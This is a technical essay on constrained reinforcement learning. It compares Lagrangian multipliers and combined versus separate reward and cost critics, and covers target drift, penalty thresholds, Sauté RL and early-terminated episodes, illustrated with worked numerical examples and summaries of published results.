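= Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

The split requires a fixed policy, so that both expectations are taken over the same future behaviour. It also requires a constant λ, so that λ can be moved outside the expectation, and the same γ in both sums.

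The training targets split in the same way:

(r − λc) + γ(Q_r′ − λQ_c′) = (r + γQ_r′) − λ(c + γQ_c′)

where the prime marks the value at the next state and action. If the learner stores values in a table, with matching starting values and equal step sizes, the two designs therefore agree after every update and not only at the end. They stop agreeing if each critic assumes its own best next action, because the action with the highest reward may not be the one with the lowest cost.

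The identity also fails when reward and cost have different discount factors. Suppose the designer wants γ = 0.99 for reward but 0.999 for cost, so that the robot takes distant hazards seriously. A hazard 100 steps ahead then has a weight of 0.90 in the cost critic, against 0.37 in a combined critic with γ = 0.99. Multiplying λ by 2.5 would correct this, but a hazard 10 steps ahead needs a factor of only 1.1, so it would count more than twice as much as it should.

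Both designs also make errors when the critics are neural networks. With separate critics, if the reward estimate is off by e_r and the cost estimate by e_c, the combined score is off by e_r − λe_c. At λ = 10, a cost error of 0.5 moves the score by 5. A single critic has only one error, but its target is harder to fit. With the same λ, an unsafe step with a cost of 1 lowers the target by 10, so the squared error comes mostly from the cost, and the network may fit small differences in reward poorly. Which design has the smaller error depends on the task.

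Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1, as many programs do, can do more damage than either. If the robot earns 0.5 on an unsafe step, the combined signal is 0.5 − λ, which the program clips to −1 for every λ above 1.5. Raising λ further does not change the signal for that step, however far over budget the robot is. A designer who uses a combined signal should remove reward clipping or apply it to r before subtracting the cost.

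A change in λ during training breaks the identity too, because the combined critic then has to relearn its values.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty can work very well when the constraint forbids something outright. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must never enter a set of failure states. For example, a robot must not fall off a shelf. In some states the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, as when the robot has gone over the edge and no action can save it. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever.

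Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty p from the reward when the agent fails. They prove that if p is above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure and earns the most reward that any safe policy can. The penalty doesn't reduce a safe policy's reward, because a safe policy never fails.

For a learner that acts in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is:

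p* = [R_lost(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

T is the longest time that an agent can survive outside the viability kernel, and R_lost is the highest reward per step there. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that takes the agent out of the kernel or keeps it outside. R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that takes the agent into the kernel or keeps it inside. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

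Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.99. The penalty threshold is about 13 if failure follows within 10 steps, about 177 if it can take 100 steps, and about 15,300 if it can take 500. The threshold grows with the delay because discounting shrinks later penalties. Lowering γ to 0.9 raises the 100-step threshold to about 420,000. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

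The penalty required also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty was enough when the satellite earned reward only for reaching its target orbit. When it earned reward for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while already on course to crash. With a reward that discouraged high speed and thrust, the required penalty was 136.

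The theorem requires a deterministic environment, training that starts from states where failure is avoidable, bounded rewards, and an upper limit on the time to failure. The proof also relies on exact values. With a neural network, changing the value of a lost state can alter the values of nearby safe states, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem hard to solve, so the best choice in practice is probably the smallest penalty that works.

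The robot with 25 permitted unsafe steps falls outside the theorem, because its budget is not zero.

### A budget that no weight can hit

A fixed weight can fail when the budget is above zero, even in a tiny problem with no learning errors. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3.

If the agent takes the risk with probability q, its average reward and its average cost are both q. The best policy within the budget is therefore q = 0.3. The weighted objective is q − λq = q(1 − λ), which has these solutions:

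| Weight | Best q for the weighted objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | 1 | Cost of 1, over budget |
| λ equal to 1 | Any value from 0 to 1 | All policies tie |
| λ above 1 | 0 | No reward, budget unused |

No value of λ makes q = 0.3 the only optimal choice. At λ = 1 it is optimal, but so are the policies that always or never take the risk. Massiani and colleagues give an almost identical example and trace the problem to randomness. The best policy for a CMDP may need to choose actions at random, while a reward, weighted or not, always has at least one best policy that doesn't.

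A second critic doesn't help if the learner still combines reward and cost into one signal. With exact critics, the risky action's reward advantage and cost advantage are both 1 − q. The combined advantage is (1 − λ)(1 − q), which is zero for every q when λ = 1. PPO-Lagrangian then gets no signal to stop at q = 0.3, and neither does a learner with a combined critic.

A cost estimate does help if the learner uses it in something other than a weighted sum. P3O's penalty applies only above the budget, so its objective here is q − κ max(0, q − 0.3). For any κ above 1, this rises until q = 0.3 and then falls, so 0.3 is the only solution. CPO can also stop there, because it applies the budget as a constraint at each policy update.

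An adaptive λ can give the right behaviour on average over training without ever producing a single policy that behaves that way. While the agent takes the risk too often, λ rises past 1 and the agent turns cautious. λ then falls below 1 and the agent takes risks again. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a place between them. The paper proves that if the agent keeps updating λ and always follows a best policy for its current value, its long-run behaviour meets the constraints and comes close to the highest possible reward. This guarantee doesn't apply if the updates stop and the agent keeps its latest policy.

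One remedy is to give the policy the weight λ as an input and keep updating λ after training. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs met every requirement. Another remedy is to average all the policies from training, but with neural networks this can require storing every version. An ordinary learner that updates λ and the policy together also switches back and forth between policies, but its switches lag behind the changes in λ. In the two-region task, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000.

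### Zero duality gap

These failures may seem to contradict a well-known theorem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the Lagrangian form of a constrained problem has the same optimal value as the original. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. In the example,

D(λ) = max over q of [q − λ(q − 0.3)] = 0.3λ + max(0, 1 − λ)

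This is 1 at λ = 0, 0.65 at λ = 0.5, 0.3 at λ = 1 and 0.6 at λ = 2. Its minimum, 0.3, equals the reward of the best policy within the budget, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem guarantees. However, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 1 may still exceed the budget.

The proof uses the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares. Any weighted average of two policies' shares is also achieved by some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted average of the two policies' rewards and costs. The highest achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before. It follows that the duality gap is zero, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget.

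Whether a fixed λ can hit a budget depends on the shape of the same curve. Maximising reward minus λ times cost picks the point where the curve's slope is λ. If the curve bends steadily, each budget has its own λ. Along a straight stretch, one λ fits every point and so can't select a particular budget, which is the case in the example, where the whole curve is a straight line. The robot has many ways of cutting across the edge of a hazard, so its curve may bend enough for a well-chosen fixed λ to come close to 25 unsafe steps.

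For a policy network, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in optimal value by

(B_r + λB_c)ε/(1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and ε measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities. λ here is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B_r, B_c and λ all equal to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, when the highest possible total reward is 100. But they point out that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so can't match every policy. A robot with such a network can't cross a hazard 30% of the time and go round it otherwise if that requires two distinct steering directions.

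### Fixed and automatic multipliers compared

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University tested how much the choice of λ matters. They trained PPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. They then chose the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and a PID update. Each setting had 10 runs of 35 million steps, with 2,480 runs in total.

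The best λ varied widely with the task and the cost limit. With a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons. Lowering the limit to 10 raised these values to 2.24 and 7.95.

The eight tasks, each tested at two cost limits, give 16 comparisons. The table shows how often each method's average cost stayed within the limit, and how often the method had the highest reward among those within the limit.

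| Method | Within the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining comparison, no method met the limit. Some missed it only slightly, such as one with an average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, and individual runs varied widely. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best, even within one task. They tried only one PID setting, without a derivative term, so better tuning might change PID's score.

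The fixed λ did poorly partly because it was hard to select. In a task where the robot drives in circles, the λ chosen for a cost limit of 25 led to an average cost of 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to the smoothing of the curves they used. The search also took a lot of computing time. At about 23 processor core-hours per run, the 250 runs with fixed multipliers took about 5,750 core-hours per task, compared with 230 for 10 runs with an automatic update.

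Their measured curves of reward against cost also differ in shape. In the circle task, reward rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off. In the button task, the slope is fairly constant. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the curve flattens and then steepens again above a cost of about 300. The proof of Paternain and colleagues implies that the best achievable curve is concave, and a concave curve can't steepen again as cost rises, so part of the Hopper curve must lie below what an ideal learner would reach. A preliminary test with SAC on the circle task produced yet another shape, with a less favourable trade-off than PPO's.

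All these runs used separate reward and cost gradients, rescaled to equal length at λ = 1. The results are therefore evidence about choosing multipliers, but a learner with a combined critic could behave differently at the same λ.

### A cost critic that changes the reward

Safety modulated policy optimization (SMPO) lies between the two designs. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train a separate cost critic, but use its prediction to change the reward and have no cost term in the policy update. They multiply each reward by the weight

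f = [b^d/(b^d − 1)] × [1 − b^(C + Q_c − d)]

where C is the cost so far in the episode, Q_c is the predicted future cost, d is the budget and b is a constant, usually 3. With a budget of 25, the weight is 0.996 when the expected total is 20, 0.67 at 24 and 0 at 25. At 26 it is −2, and at 27 it is −8. The reward thus stays almost intact until the robot is about to run out of budget, whereas a multiplier charges the same price for every unsafe step.

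Unlike subtracting a cost, multiplying the reward by a negative weight doesn't penalize a step whose reward is negative or zero. If the robot moves away from the goal and earns −0.1, a weight of −8 turns this into +0.8, and a reward of zero stays zero. Zhang and Guo describe the weight as acting on positive rewards, so a designer should first shift the rewards to make them positive. The modulated reward also depends on the cost so far, which the policy doesn't receive unless the designer adds it to the observation.

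Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget that started at 50 and tightened to 25 over 50 rounds of training. SMPO's costs ended close to the budget, and it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks. CPO and plain PPO went well over budget. When Zhang and Guo stopped the policy gradient from passing through the cost critic, the reward rose more slowly and varied more between runs. Each result is an average of only three runs. The comparison also doesn't include a combined critic, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the cost critic and how much from the curved penalty.

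## What a changing multiplier does to a combined critic

When the learner raises λ, a combined critic's correct value falls in every state that leads to future cost, even though the policy hasn't changed. This target drift leaves the network's predictions fitted to the old λ, so they rate dangerous actions too highly until further training corrects them.

With separate critics, λ enters only the final sum, V_r − λV_c, so a change takes full effect at the next policy update.

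A state's combined value is linear in λ, so raising λ by Δ lowers the correct value by Δ·V_c, where V_c is the state's expected future cost. This drop is zero in states with no future cost and largest in the most dangerous ones.

### Two loops and 69 sweeps

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action leads to a loop with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the safe action leads to a loop with a reward of 0.5 and no cost. With γ = 0.99, a reward or cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

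| Loop | V_r | V_c | Correct value at λ = 0.4 | Correct value at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Now λ jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. With separate critics, the risky loop's score becomes 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 immediately, and the safe action ranks higher. A combined critic starts from its old value of 60. If the learner updates every state once per sweep with the one-step target, the risky loop's value changes by

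V ← (1 − 0.6) + 0.99V

The first sweep lowers the value only from 60 to 59.8, because almost all of the target is the critic's own old prediction. After k sweeps, the value is 40 + 20 × 0.99^k. It is still 58.1 after 10 sweeps and takes 69 to drop below 50. Until then, the critic ranks the two loops in the wrong order. The delay grows with the planning horizon, from 7 sweeps at γ = 0.9 to 693 at γ = 0.999.

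Rescaling the reward doesn't help. The code in Safe Policy Optimization divides by 1 + λ after both critics have made their estimates, so the division doesn't affect their targets. If a designer instead trains a combined critic on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), the safe loop's correct value drifts too, from 35.7 to 31.3, and the ranking takes 76 sweeps to reverse.

### How long the delay lasts in practice

PPO usually has a much shorter delay, because its value targets include many sampled steps, and the learner calculates those with the new λ. With a GAE weight of w, each update in the loop example leaves this fraction of the error:

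γ(1 − w)/(1 − γw)

For γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, the fraction of the error that remains after each update is 0.83, and the ranking reverses after 4 updates instead of 69. In a training run of 333 batches, like the Safety Gym runs of Ray and colleagues, 4 updates are about 1% of training and 69 are about a fifth. The calculation assumes long rollouts and a network that fits its targets fully at every update. With rollouts of only 10 steps, as in massively parallel training, at least 90% of the error remains after each update, and the reversal takes at least 7 updates.

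Real agents also learn mainly about the states they visit. Suppose the agent has settled in the safe loop and λ falls back to 0.4. The risky loop is worth 60 again, but the combined critic last valued it at 40 and has no new data to correct this. The agent stays too cautious until it happens to revisit the risky loop. Separate critics with stored values of 100 for reward and 100 for cost give the right score of 60 without another visit.

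The error is smaller when λ changes slowly. If λ rises by a small amount at each one-step sweep, the combined critic eventually lags by γ/(1 − γ) = 99 sweeps. It then overestimates the value of the risky loop by 9.9 if λ rises by 0.001 per sweep, and by 0.99 if λ rises by 0.0001. This is why the convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues requires λ to change more slowly than the critic. Even so, if λ starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.001 per sweep, the safe loop becomes the better choice after 100 sweeps, but the combined critic ranks it higher only after 184. A slow multiplier also leaves an unsafe policy over budget for longer.

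With a GAE weight of 0.95, the lag is about 5 updates. The default learning rate for λ in Safe Policy Optimization is 0.035. If λ rose by that much at every update, a combined critic would score the risky loop as though λ were about 0.17 lower than it was.

### How the lag makes the multiplier overshoot

A lagging critic also affects λ itself, because λ keeps rising for as long as the agent stays over budget. Suppose the agent in the loop example always takes the action with the higher estimated value. The budget for discounted cost is 30 and the step size for λ is 0.001. Each update raises λ by 0.07 while the agent takes the risky action and lowers it by 0.03 while it takes the safe one. Starting from λ = 0.4, with one critic update after each change in λ, the agent switches to the safe action at these points:

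| Critic | Updates before the switch | λ at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 0.54 |
| Combined, GAE weight of 0.95 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Combined, one-step targets | 17 | 1.59 |

The correct switching point is λ = 0.5. With one-step targets, λ overshoots it by more than 1 and then takes at least 36 updates to come back down, while the agent uses none of its budget.

Training with separate critics doesn't settle on a steady policy here either. λ moves between about 0.47 and 0.57 indefinitely, and the agent keeps switching between the loops. This is another budget that no fixed λ can hit, even with perfect critics.

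### The evidence for dedicated critics

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) gives target drift as a reason for separate critics. The researchers trained SAC agents to navigate game worlds under up to five constraints, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. For K constraints, they used K + 1 critics, one for the reward and one for each constraint, because otherwise every multiplier adjustment would quickly change the scale of what the critics had to predict. In their main test environment, the agents updated their networks every 200 steps and their multipliers every 2,000, so a combined critic would have had ten small-batch updates to adapt to each new set of multipliers. Roy and colleagues present separate critics as an implementation choice and don't measure how much they help.

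Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same problem for groups of agents, such as the energy controllers of neighbouring buildings. They show that the derivative of the combined value with respect to λ is −V_C, where V_C is the cost value. If the learner estimates V_R and V_C separately and combines them using the current λ, the combined value responds correctly to small changes in λ, provided that V_C is accurate. In their simple simulated environment, agents using this estimate reached a safe joint policy sooner.

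Yang, Huang and Wang (2026) make the most direct theoretical case in *Why Dedicated Critics*. They prove that target drift biases a mixed critic but not dedicated critics for the reward and each constraint. The loop example shows what such a bias can look like. It has no randomness, yet the combined critic overrates the risky loop by 20 just after λ jumps. Collecting a larger batch at the same λ wouldn't reduce this error.

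Yang, Huang and Wang focus on problems with several constraints. If the multiplier for collisions rises by 0.2 and the one for energy use falls by 0.1, a state's correct combined value changes by −0.2 times its future collision cost plus 0.1 times its future energy cost. The two changes may cancel out in one state and leave a large error in another. Yang, Huang and Wang tested both designs in a simple example and in realistic power-system control, where only the dedicated critics satisfied the constraints.

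Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) later applied the same design in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*. They trained a PPO controller to charge and discharge shared batteries in local electricity networks with rooftop solar panels and electric cars. The controller has one reward critic and three cost critics, for the size of voltage violations, the number of violations and the overloading of power lines. The learner applies the multipliers only when it combines the four advantages.

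Huang and colleagues compared this controller with an otherwise identical one that had a single critic for all three costs. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 100 test days, on simulated networks with 33 and 69 connection points.

| Network | Cost critics | Operating cost (AUD per day) | Size of voltage violations (×10⁻³) | Number of voltage violations (×10⁻²) | Line overload (×10⁻³) |
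|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points | One | 1,408.6 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| 33 points | Three | 1,382.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| 69 points | One | 3,118.4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| 69 points | Three | 3,060.7 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Using three cost critics instead of one roughly halved the size of voltage violations on the smaller network and reduced it by 41% on the larger one. The differences in line overload were smaller than the spread between results. Both controllers had a separate reward critic, so the comparison doesn't test a single critic trained on reward minus cost. It also doesn't isolate the effect of target drift. If the single cost critic adds the three costs with fixed weights, its target doesn't depend on the multipliers, and its poorer results would come from losing the distinction between the constraints.

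As printed, the paper's equations form each value target by adding the standardised advantage to the critic's prediction. Standardised advantages average zero over the batch, so the targets would have the same average as the current predictions, and the critic could never learn the overall level of reward or cost. An implementation needs to use the raw advantages in the targets instead.

Separate critics can also help when no multiplier is changing. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk and reach for targets at the same time, using either a single critic or a separate critic for each objective. The robot with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times faster. The problem was not constrained, so drift from a multiplier can't explain the gain. *Two-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-Based Volt-Var Control* gives another possible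 reason. It uses separate critics for power loss and voltage violations because the two have different mathematical properties, and each critic is easier to train on its own. If dedicated critics do better in a power-system experiment, the gain may therefore come from both easier learning and the absence of drift.

### Giving the multiplier to the critic

A designer could keep a single critic and add λ to its inputs. The critic would then learn V(s, λ), whose correct value depends on λ. A jump in λ from 0.4 to 0.6 would no longer make the old predictions wrong, because the network would evaluate the state with the new λ as input.

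*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) tests a similar idea for agents that train in several environments at once. The critic, but not the policy, receives an index of the environment, so it can fit a different value for each one. This needs no extra experience and very few extra parameters, and neither the critic nor the index is needed after training. However, the set of environments is fixed, whereas λ can take any non-negative value and often reaches new ones during training. Tabas and colleagues warn that giving λ to the critic doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for values it hasn't yet been trained on.

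The learner can reduce this problem by storing reward and cost separately. It can then calculate r − λc for many values of λ from the same steps and train the critic on all of them, including values the multiplier hasn't reached yet. The network still has to learn that the value is linear in λ. Separate outputs for V_r and V_c build this in, but the critic is then no longer a combined critic.

### Sources of instability that separate critics don't remove

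Any critic's target moves whenever the policy changes, even if the target doesn't include λ. A change in λ also changes the policy, so it still affects separate critics indirectly. *Functional Critics Are Essential for Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the moving target by giving the critic a description of the policy as an input.

Separate critics also have errors, and λ multiplies the error in the cost estimate. In the loop example at λ = 0.6, underestimating the risky loop's cost by 17 ranks it above the safe loop, since 100 − 0.6 × 83 = 50.2. Unlike the error from drift, this one persists if the cost critic has a lasting bias. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that systematic errors in value estimates can affect reward and cost terms unequally, which gives one of them too much weight.

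A multiplier that grows without limit can destabilise separate critics through the policy. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, for 7.5 million steps, and then replacing the requirement with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. The multiplier kept rising and the policy updates became larger and larger. The critics' loss diverged and performance collapsed, although no critic had λ in its target. Roy and colleagues prevented this by normalising the weights:

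λ_k = exp(z_k)/(exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j))

The learner adjusts a number z_k for each constraint and keeps a_0 constant. The reward gets the remaining weight, so the weights add up to 1. With a combined critic, this remedy would worsen the drift, because raising one constraint's weight lowers the weights of the reward and every other constraint.

Multipliers can also oscillate within a moderate range, as Stooke and colleagues observed in Safety Gym. In this case λ lags behind the policy, and separate critics don't remove that lag. They remove only the lag in target drift, where the critic lags behind λ.

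In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a case where the multiplier's lag is especially harmful. They limit the expected future cost in every state, not just the average over episodes. Each state then needs its own multiplier, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). The network generalises between states, so raising the penalty inside a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy starts visiting different states, further training can erase penalties still needed elsewhere.

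Their learner has separate critics for reward and cost, with two networks for each, and stabilises the multiplier in two ways. It adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective, which gives cost the following weight in the policy update:

λ(s) + ρ × excess(s)

The weight is λ(s) + ρ × excess, or zero if that sum is negative. The excess is the predicted future cost minus the limit, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. With λ(s) = 0.5, ρ = 2 and an excess of 0.3, the weight rises to 1.1 immediately, before the multiplier network has changed. The penalty term ρ × excess acts like the proportional term in PID control.

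Zhang, Yang and colleagues also change how the multiplier network is trained. The usual method, gradient ascent, adjusts the network's parameters to raise λ(s) wherever cost is too high, but the resulting change in λ(s) depends on the shape of the network. They instead calculate the multiplier that each state should have, 1.1 in this example, and fit the network to these values by regression. When λ(s) has reached 1.1 and the excess has fallen to zero, the cost weight is still 1.1, so it does not jump at the handover.

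Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per task. SAC learners with an ordinary multiplier or an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the reward. The new method had the best overall balance of reward and cost. In a further test, they kept the quadratic penalty but went back to training the multiplier network by gradient ascent. Training became less stable and final performance fell, even though the learner still had separate critics for reward and cost.

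The convergence proof assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, that total reward is concave in the policy, and that predicted cost is convex in it. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet these conditions, so the evidence that the method is stable in practice comes from the experiments.

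## Putting the constraint into the state or into the ending of episodes

A designer can keep one critic and avoid target drift by changing the problem the agent faces. One option is to add the remaining budget to the agent's state and penalise the agent once the budget runs out. Another is to cut off its reward after a violation. Both leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged.

### A budget in the observation

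Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent one extra input, z, which is its remaining safety budget. The name is short for "safety augmented". The input starts at the budget d, and the program updates it after every step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c, with z_0 = d

Here c_t is the cost of step t and γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Dividing by γ_c accounts for the fact that later costs count for less in a discounted total, so the remaining budget covers more of them. With γ_c = 0.99, a budget of 2 grows to about 5.5 over 100 steps with no cost. With γ_c = 1, z is the budget minus the cost so far. Sootla and colleagues use γ_c = 1 in all their experiments and divide z by d so that the input starts at 1.

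The learner trains on a modified reward, which is the ordinary reward r_t when z_t is zero or more and −n when z_t is negative, where the designer chooses the penalty n. The table follows a robot with a budget of 2, γ_c = 1 and n = 10.

| Step | Budget before | Reward earned | Cost | Budget after | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
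| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

The robot goes over budget at step 4, but the penalty starts at step 5 because the rule checks the budget at the start of each step. An overrun on the last step of an episode would therefore receive no penalty. A program can avoid this by checking the budget after each step.

Without z in the observation, the same position could give a reward of 0.3 or −10, depending on a history that neither the policy nor the critic receives as input. Including z makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard algorithms apply. Sootla and colleagues changed only the code around the environment and then ran PPO, SAC and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method that CPO extends.

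### A limit on every episode

A robot can meet an average budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode by taking 100 in every fourth episode and none in the others. Sauté RL penalises this behaviour. Because z returns to 25 at the start of each episode, unused budget from the safe episodes doesn't carry over, and the fourth episode brings a penalty at every step after the overrun. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, any optimal policy with a finite value stays within budget with probability 1, because any chance of an overrun would make a policy's expected value infinitely bad.

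With a finite penalty, a policy can still maximize expected return by risking an overrun. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 to the reward and an overrun would leave the robot with 100 steps at −10 each. Ignoring discounting, taking the shortcut raises the expected return if the risk of an overrun is below about 0.2%. Raising n lowers this threshold but greatly widens the range of values the critic has to fit. On a double-pendulum task with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes far over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new outliers. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 in their other double-pendulum experiments.

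On the same task, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO met the budget on average, but their behavior was careful from some starting positions and reckless from others. TRPO with Sauté had the best overall performance. On Safety Gym, it kept all but a few episodes within budget, but its average reward was lower because the robot sacrificed the task for safety in a few episodes. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO earned more reward but regularly exceeded the budget, partly because both limit only the average cost.

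Because the budget is an input, the designer can also change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with random starting budgets between 5 and 100, and these policies handled budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

### What the extra input costs

The policy now must learn what to do in each position at each level of remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method can need less data. When they removed z from the observation but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum agent became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. In a simpler pendulum task, where every episode started in nearly the same position, removing z did little harm.

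The penalty also wastes experience early in training. If an untrained robot uses up its budget in the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the other 800 steps each earn a reward of −n, so they contain no information about how to reach the goal. Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training either. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a constraint that must hold with probability 1 can cause problems for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that critics approximate.

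Each additional constraint needs its own budget input. Sootla and colleagues did not test more than one constraint, but *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, describes an extension to several budgets.

### Penalising only the episodes that overspend

Sauté RL gives the same penalty for a small overrun as for a large one, if both begin at the same step. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), make the penalty proportional to the cost. They add the cost so far, C, to the observation and leave the reward alone while the episode is within budget. On the step that crosses the limit, they subtract λ(C + c)/γ^t from the reward, and on later steps λc/γ^t. Dividing by γ^t cancels the discount, so an episode with discounted reward R and total cost D has the value:

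R if D ≤ d, and R − λD if D > d

Ignoring discounting, the five steps in the table above have a total reward of 1.7 and a total cost of 3. With λ = 0.5, the episode is worth 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2. An episode with a cost of 2 would receive no penalty, whereas a Lagrangian learner with the same λ would subtract 1 from it. Dividing by γ^t is awkward in long episodes because, at γ = 0.99, it multiplies a penalty at step 500 by about 150.

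Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with three routes and a budget of 4. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The policy must take each route at least 10% of the time. Their penalty applies only to the first two routes, so the third becomes the best choice once 8 − 5λ < 3, or λ > 1. The Lagrangian penalty also penalizes the third route, so λ must exceed 2.5. Both methods then settle on the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time. Its average reward is 4 and its average cost is 3.4, although the paper prints 3.8.

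The smaller λ is convenient but doesn't produce a better policy here. Taking the costly routes half the time would meet the average budget exactly and earn 5.5. Neither penalty can single out this mixture, for the same reason a fixed weight can't.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a solution meets the average budget whenever

λ ≥ (R_free − R_strict)/(d − C_in)

R_free is the best reward without a constraint, and R_strict is the best reward if no episode may exceed the budget. C_in is the most that episodes within the budget can contribute to the average cost. In the route example without the 10% rule, the threshold is (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5. But if some policy can reach exactly the budget in every episode, the denominator is zero and the theorem gives no finite threshold. This happens, for example, with a robot that can take exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode.

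Two learners use this penalty. Safe DQN, for tasks with a small set of possible actions, has no cost critic. It starts with a high λ and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever the worst recent episode is within budget, down to a minimum. Safe SAC uses two cost critics to rule out actions that would lead it to go over budget. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 15, Safe SAC had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit, ahead of FOCOPS. Because Safe SAC has cost critics, this result is not evidence for a single-network design. In a grid world, Safe DQN met its limit and earned about as much reward as Safe SAC, though it learned more slowly.

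### Ending the episode at the first violation

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end the episode with a final reward r_e as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this early-terminated problem (ET-MDP) has the same optimal policy as the constrained one if r_e is low enough.

The value of r_e matters because ending an episode early can lose less reward than continuing. In their maze task, the agent loses 0.1 per step until it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts up to 32 steps. If r_e is zero, an agent that doesn't find the goal loses 3.2 by wandering safely but only 0.1 by stepping into lava at once. Wandering is better only if r_e is below −3.1.

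Ending episodes saves the agent from learning about places it should never enter. Sun and colleagues found that simulated walkers learned to walk when a fall ended the episode and failed to learn when it didn't. But an untrained agent that keeps hitting the limit sees little beyond its starting area. Sun and colleagues address this with two recurrent networks that summarise recent steps for the policy and the critic. Their learner has no cost critic, but the recurrent networks add complexity.

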